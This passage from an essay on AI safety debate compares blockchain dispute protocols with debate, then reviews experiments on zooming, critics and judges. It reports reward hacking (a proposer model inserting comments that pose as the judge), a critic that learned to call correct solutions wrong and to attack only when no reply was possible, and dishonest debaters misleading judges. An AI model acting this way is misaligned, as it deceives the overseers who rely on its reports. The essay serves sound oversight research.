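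BoLD, the protocol that replaced it, makes each party commit at the start to every intermediate state of the calculation by posting a single fingerprint. The correct fingerprint allows only one answer at each split, and any honest party can give that answer if the original poster stops defending it, so an attacker gains nothing by pretending to defend the correct result and then giving up. Honest parties need only one deposit among them on the correct result, and they don't have to trust each other.

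Computing all those fingerprints could take too long. For a calculation of 2⁵⁵ steps, or about 36 quadrillion, the parties can first compare 2³⁰ blocks of 2²⁵ steps each. Once they find the first block they disagree on, they compute fingerprints for the 2²⁵ steps inside it. The search still takes 55 halvings, but each party computes about a billion fingerprints instead of 36 quadrillion. The version Alvarez and colleagues built uses three such levels.

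They also compared BoLD with Cartesi, the tournament system described in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. Cartesi pairs competing claims and eliminates the loser of each pair. The comparison assumes that each challenge period lasts one week.

| Levels | False claims at each level | Does the attacker block messages? | BoLD | Cartesi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | No | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
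| 2 | 8 | No | 1–2 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 3 | 4 | No | 1–2 weeks | 27 weeks |

BoLD's own developers made the comparison, and they had to fill in some details of Cartesi's multi-level design themselves. Cartesi also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. In its single-level version, an honest party's costs grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, while in BoLD they grow in proportion to that number. The Block reported in *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* that Arbitrum now uses BoLD, that anyone can take part, and that disputes end within about 12 days.

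Narrowing the dispute accounts for most of the cost, and it can also take most of the effort in a debate. Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on its research forum, estimates that a simpler one-level version would cost about 1.3 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per dispute. The 26 halvings account for 98% of this and the final check for 2%.

### Which features carry over to debate

The strongest guarantees in computing depend on a calculation having only one correct record. An honest party can produce this record by running the program, then compare fingerprints to find the first disagreement. Obfuscated arguments aren't a problem in this setting because the party doesn't need to know beforehand where the error is. In AI safety debate, however, a debater often knows that an answer is wrong without having a complete record to compare it with.

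For the same reason, debate can't easily copy BoLD's protection against bad defenders. Two honest debaters may support the same answer with different subclaims, so one can't simply take over the other's argument. A debater can also lose by defending a true answer badly, as in Arbitrum's original protocol. Developers can have other debaters argue for the same answer from the start, but that takes another debate.

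Debate has only a partial substitute for fingerprints. Cross-examination can record what a debater meant at an earlier stage, but the answer is another sentence, which the debaters may interpret differently.

Charging for disputes is easier to copy in debate, and Barnes and Christiano already do so with their penalty. The 1852 rule on costs similarly made parties pay for issues they lost. An honest rollup user can be confident of getting the deposit back because a computer checks the last step exactly, but a debate judge is fallible. An honest debater may therefore lose the payment as well as the debate, and so may be reluctant to challenge a claim that is false but hard to explain.

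Debate could also borrow the repleader. Before ruling on the last claim, a judge would check whether the ruling could affect the answer to the original question, and send the debaters back if it couldn't. A second judge could do this check, much as common-law courts had a jury decide the fact and judges decide whether it mattered. But this judge would have to follow every inference on the path, which is some of the work that narrowing was supposed to avoid.

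Keeping several issues open, as modern courts do, would protect an honest debater who picks the wrong objection. It would also quickly use up the judge's time. If the debaters pursued three objections in every round, a six-round debate would end with 3⁶ = 729 claims to judge instead of one.

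## What happens when people and language models try it?

Few experiments have tested zooming directly. In most studies of debate, the judge reads the whole exchange before ruling, so the results show whether having an opponent helps but not whether narrowing the dispute does. Two projects based the verdict on the last claim: OpenAI's debates between people in 2019, and a 2026 attempt to train small language models on prover-estimator debate. Neither produced evidence that zooming reliably leads a judge to the right answer.

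### People debating physics puzzles

OpenAI's debaters argued about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong, and avoided any that one simple argument would settle. They were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to test it on looser reasoning.

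The team mostly tested its rules internally instead of recruiting outside judges and debaters. When a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers described the tactic, changed the rules and tried again. Recursion made it harder for dishonest debaters to dodge questions, but arguing about one short claim at a time made ambiguous wording a bigger problem. Cross-examination seemed to reduce that problem in the examples the team tried, but the team still had no rules that could deal with obfuscated arguments.

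The team published no success rate, so these debates show which tactics defeated early versions of the rules, but not how often judges chose correctly under the final version. The team's standard for success was partly subjective, since the experimenters and participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. People who hadn't helped develop the rules might also have found them harder to follow, or found new ways around them.

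### Training a prover and an estimator

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The test used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Once the prover and estimator had narrowed this to a simple enough claim, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked it several times. The outcome of the debate depended on the majority verdict on that one claim.

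Both players began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. After every iteration, the researchers adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts. They measured its errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimator's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. An estimator that always gives 50% gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 0. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

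Neither player clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows how the debates went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the leaf was not directly related to that subclaim. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. In a debate like this, even a perfect ruling on the leaf does little to answer the original question. English courts had the same problem when the parties narrowed a case to an irrelevant issue.

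Guan and Hou argue that these problems reinforced each other. Incoherent subclaims made the stronger model's rulings less reliable, which gave the estimator poor training data. The estimator's erratic probabilities then gave the prover nothing consistent to learn from. They conclude that models won't necessarily learn to follow incentives that are good in theory, and that the failure was structural and not merely due to the models' small size.

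The experiment doesn't establish that last point, because testing a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts doesn't show whether the protocol would reward a more capable model for honesty. The summary of Guan and Hou also describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that barely changed during training can't have learned to exploit them much.

The researchers also changed the estimator's goal. In theory, its payoff is the opposite of the prover's, but they trained it only to match the stronger model's verdicts. They describe using the ruling on a leaf to label the claims above it as well. A false claim can have a true leaf beneath it, so some of these labels could have been wrong even when the ruling was right.

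The test also did not show whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, as it was designed to do, because the debates were shallow and the researchers did not plant hidden flaws in them. They recommend checking that leaf rulings are reliable, then collecting coherent breakdowns and training the estimator alone, before training the two players together again.

### Finding the disputed point without fighting over it

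*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a procedure in which two AI consultants look for the crux of their disagreement and may change their answers. The researchers compared it with an ordinary debate in which each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. They used 620 difficult questions on which a pair of models had given different answers, and weaker models judged both procedures.

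Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative procedure and 49.2% with debate. They did better than with debate, at 57.0%, when they read two consultants' separate arguments with no exchange between the consultants. But they would have been right 64.6% of the time if they had always trusted the more accurate consultant in each pair.

The judge rarely had to rule on a crux because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mostly shows how often two models can agree on the right answer, and the judge did little to catch the wrong answers they agreed on.

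*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a forum post from April 2026, tested what happens when a judge can check only a few facts. The author invented three fictional worlds and wrote 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions of the worlds, debated each question for three rounds. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but could ask another model whether they supported particular statements. The judge then ruled on the whole transcript.

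| Facts the judge could check | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, it checked an essentially true statement by the honest debater, but the other model answered no because the description didn't mention one detail. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, it confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument.

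Zooming should help with the second kind of error if each round must address a disputed point, because an honest debater has no reason to dispute a true but irrelevant statement. It could make the first kind worse, because an honest debater who slightly overstates the one claim the debate depends on may lose the whole debate.

### Why most experiments judge the whole exchange

In a progress update on its debate research from fall 2023, Anthropic described a plan that deliberately left out the argument tree and did not ask the judge to focus on a single crux. The company expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to settle and perhaps others impossible. It planned to let debates end undecided when neither side made a complete case, partly to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

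In its experiment, two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story the judge couldn't read, without seeing the other's argument. After 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no arguments. The 2023 and 2024 experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues also had judges rule on whole exchanges. They mainly tested whether debate helps a judge choose between given answers, while several newer studies test whether training through debate improves a model's own answers.

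### Training a model against a critic

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can earn more reward by exploiting the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. Bob, the same model in a different role, argued that her solution was wrong. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read her solution and his argument and gave eight separate verdicts. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

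Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The difference in the peaks is small, and the researchers considered it more important that accuracy with Bob did not fall as training continued. Developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

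This training didn't use zooming. Bob could point to one false step, but the judge still had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. If Alice had made a mistake in her reasoning, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. According to the paper, this is much harder than spotting an error in one step and gives up some of debate's theoretical advantage. With zooming, the judge would only have to rule on the disputed step, but Alice would lose some debates in which she had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

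In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. Bob learned to tell whether Alice's solutions were right, but made only slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge. This suggests that an honest opponent may recognize a false solution and still lose. A narrower dispute might make persuasion easier, but the study didn't test that.

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The announcement of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says this was tolerable because users would see only Alice's first answer, so Bob may mislead the judge as long as training against him improves her solutions. A debate whose verdict people rely on directly would need a more honest critic.

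Another team reported a similar experiment in July 2026, with a more worrying result. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, and again the judge saw the whole exchange. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to call them wrong even when they were correct. In the longer format, the critic often began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge came to reject correct solutions more often. The team published only one training run per format, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. The DeepMind researchers suspect that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and that the other team had to restrict the model's hidden reasoning to leave room for improvement.

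### Testing more rounds without training

Retraining a model for every set of rules is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the exchanges. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from increasingly large samples imitates the effect of training a model to win.

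The study used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, when the proposer selected solutions that pleased the judge, it won more often but was right less often. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. But on the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and giving the model more time to think helped more than debate.

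In Arcadia's experiment, selecting better critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. DeepMind's preliminary tests suggest that the critic's training does matter, because critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, since a proposer in real training can learn tricks that work on many questions, and a fixed critic may not adapt to them. Arcadia's method couldn't capture such tricks, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics.

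The extra rounds in this study gave the judge more to read but did not narrow the question. Testing deep zooming this way would be difficult because the number of exchanges multiplies with each round. One question already required about 52,500 model responses and cost around $500. Arcadia says it is particularly interested in next testing protocols that split problems into simpler subclaims.

The debaters also had no hidden space to think, so the judge saw every flaw a critic proposed and then withdrew. A critic often did this several times before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge no longer trusted it. Under rules that allow only one objection to decide the debate, the same critic might have committed to the first false flaw.

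### Which judges benefit

Even a useful critic may not help a judge who accepts everything it says. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on eight combinations of models and subjects. The judge read the whole exchange. Debate clearly improved accuracy in five of them, with gains from 2.5 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems to about 11 on logic puzzles. In the other three, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

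Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The weakest judges mostly summarized the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. In an earlier version of the study, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic lowered some judges' verification rates by tens of percentage points. Such judges would still have to check the disputed step after zooming, though this would be less work than checking the whole argument.

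Stronger judges also depended heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

A commenter objected that this was hardly debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The commenter also worried about the study's main measure, macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores poorly. Consultancy judges often accepted everything. On the logic puzzles, one judge who did so was 60.8% accurate because 60.8% of the solutions were correct. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which still favored debate in the same five combinations. The objection about the cooperative critic remains, which limits what we can learn from the study about debates between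 opponents.

Debates between opponents did help people in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which recruited 507 participants across several formats. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and judges again read the whole exchange. People who heard from a single consultant did not improve. After debate, judges were right 57.6% of the time, far below OpenAI's target of 90%. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%.

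More confident verdicts were more often correct. In a larger group that included judges who later discussed the debate, 61.3% were right overall. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the group. Combining several people's votes also helped. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before. Having judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. If these results carry over to zooming, developers should have several people rule on the last claim separately instead of asking them to reach a consensus.

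When Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, acted as the judge, its score fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. A format that helps people may therefore lower the score of a small model that judges in their place.

### Criticizing the criticism

Some training for mathematical proofs already uses a shallow form of zooming. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a proof, a verifier looks for errors, and a further check asks whether those errors are real. The question narrows from whether the whole proof is correct to whether a particular error exists. No model has to defend the proof against the verifier, and the process stops after this second step.

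The further check greatly reduced the number of faults the verifier imagined. Invented criticisms were also a weakness in the July and DeepMind experiments, where the critic gained by persuading the judge. The finished system performed strongly on competition mathematics, but its developers combined the check with several other methods, so this result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

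*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people benefited from judging criticisms of earlier criticisms. It suggests that this worked partly because each level moved their attention from specific details to more general principles, whereas zooming moves it toward smaller details. The paper also recommends training models to find critical errors, because a model can otherwise respond to earlier criticisms by merely combining their verdicts.

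### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares zooming rules while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use the same questions, debaters and judges, and vary only whether the critic, the dishonest debater, the judge or a random draw picks the branch. A second test would keep the branch rule fixed and vary the depth limit. In both, researchers would record how often the debate reached a false leaf and how often the judge ruled correctly on it, because a wrong verdict can come from either step.

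Guan and Hou came close to designing such a comparison. Besides prover-estimator debate, they described a version in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, with the same depth limit and number of branches, but they reported no results for that version.

The test would also need to control how much the judge sees. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a weak judge classifies an image from 4 of its 36 cells, and every protocol gets the same budget for selecting what the judge sees. A comparable text-based study could fix the judge's total reading time. Otherwise, a deeper debate might do better because it contains more text, or worse because the judge gets tired.

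Researchers would need about 900 debates under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct verdicts. Testing four branch rules would take 3,600 debates, or 600 hours of judging at ten minutes each. Reusing the same questions under every rule could reduce this number. For the depth test, researchers could save money by truncating finished debates at different points, but debaters who know the limit may argue differently from the start.

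Several other parts of zooming also remain untested in these studies:

- Nobody tried the weighted random draw that Li and colleagues proposed, or measured how fragile real arguments are under their rule.
- None of the language-model experiments used cross-examination.
- The studies in which training improved a model's answers used mathematics problems with known solutions. They don't show whether training would also work for research plans or policy advice, where nobody has an answer key.
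- None of the model experiments deliberately tested capable debaters against obfuscated arguments.
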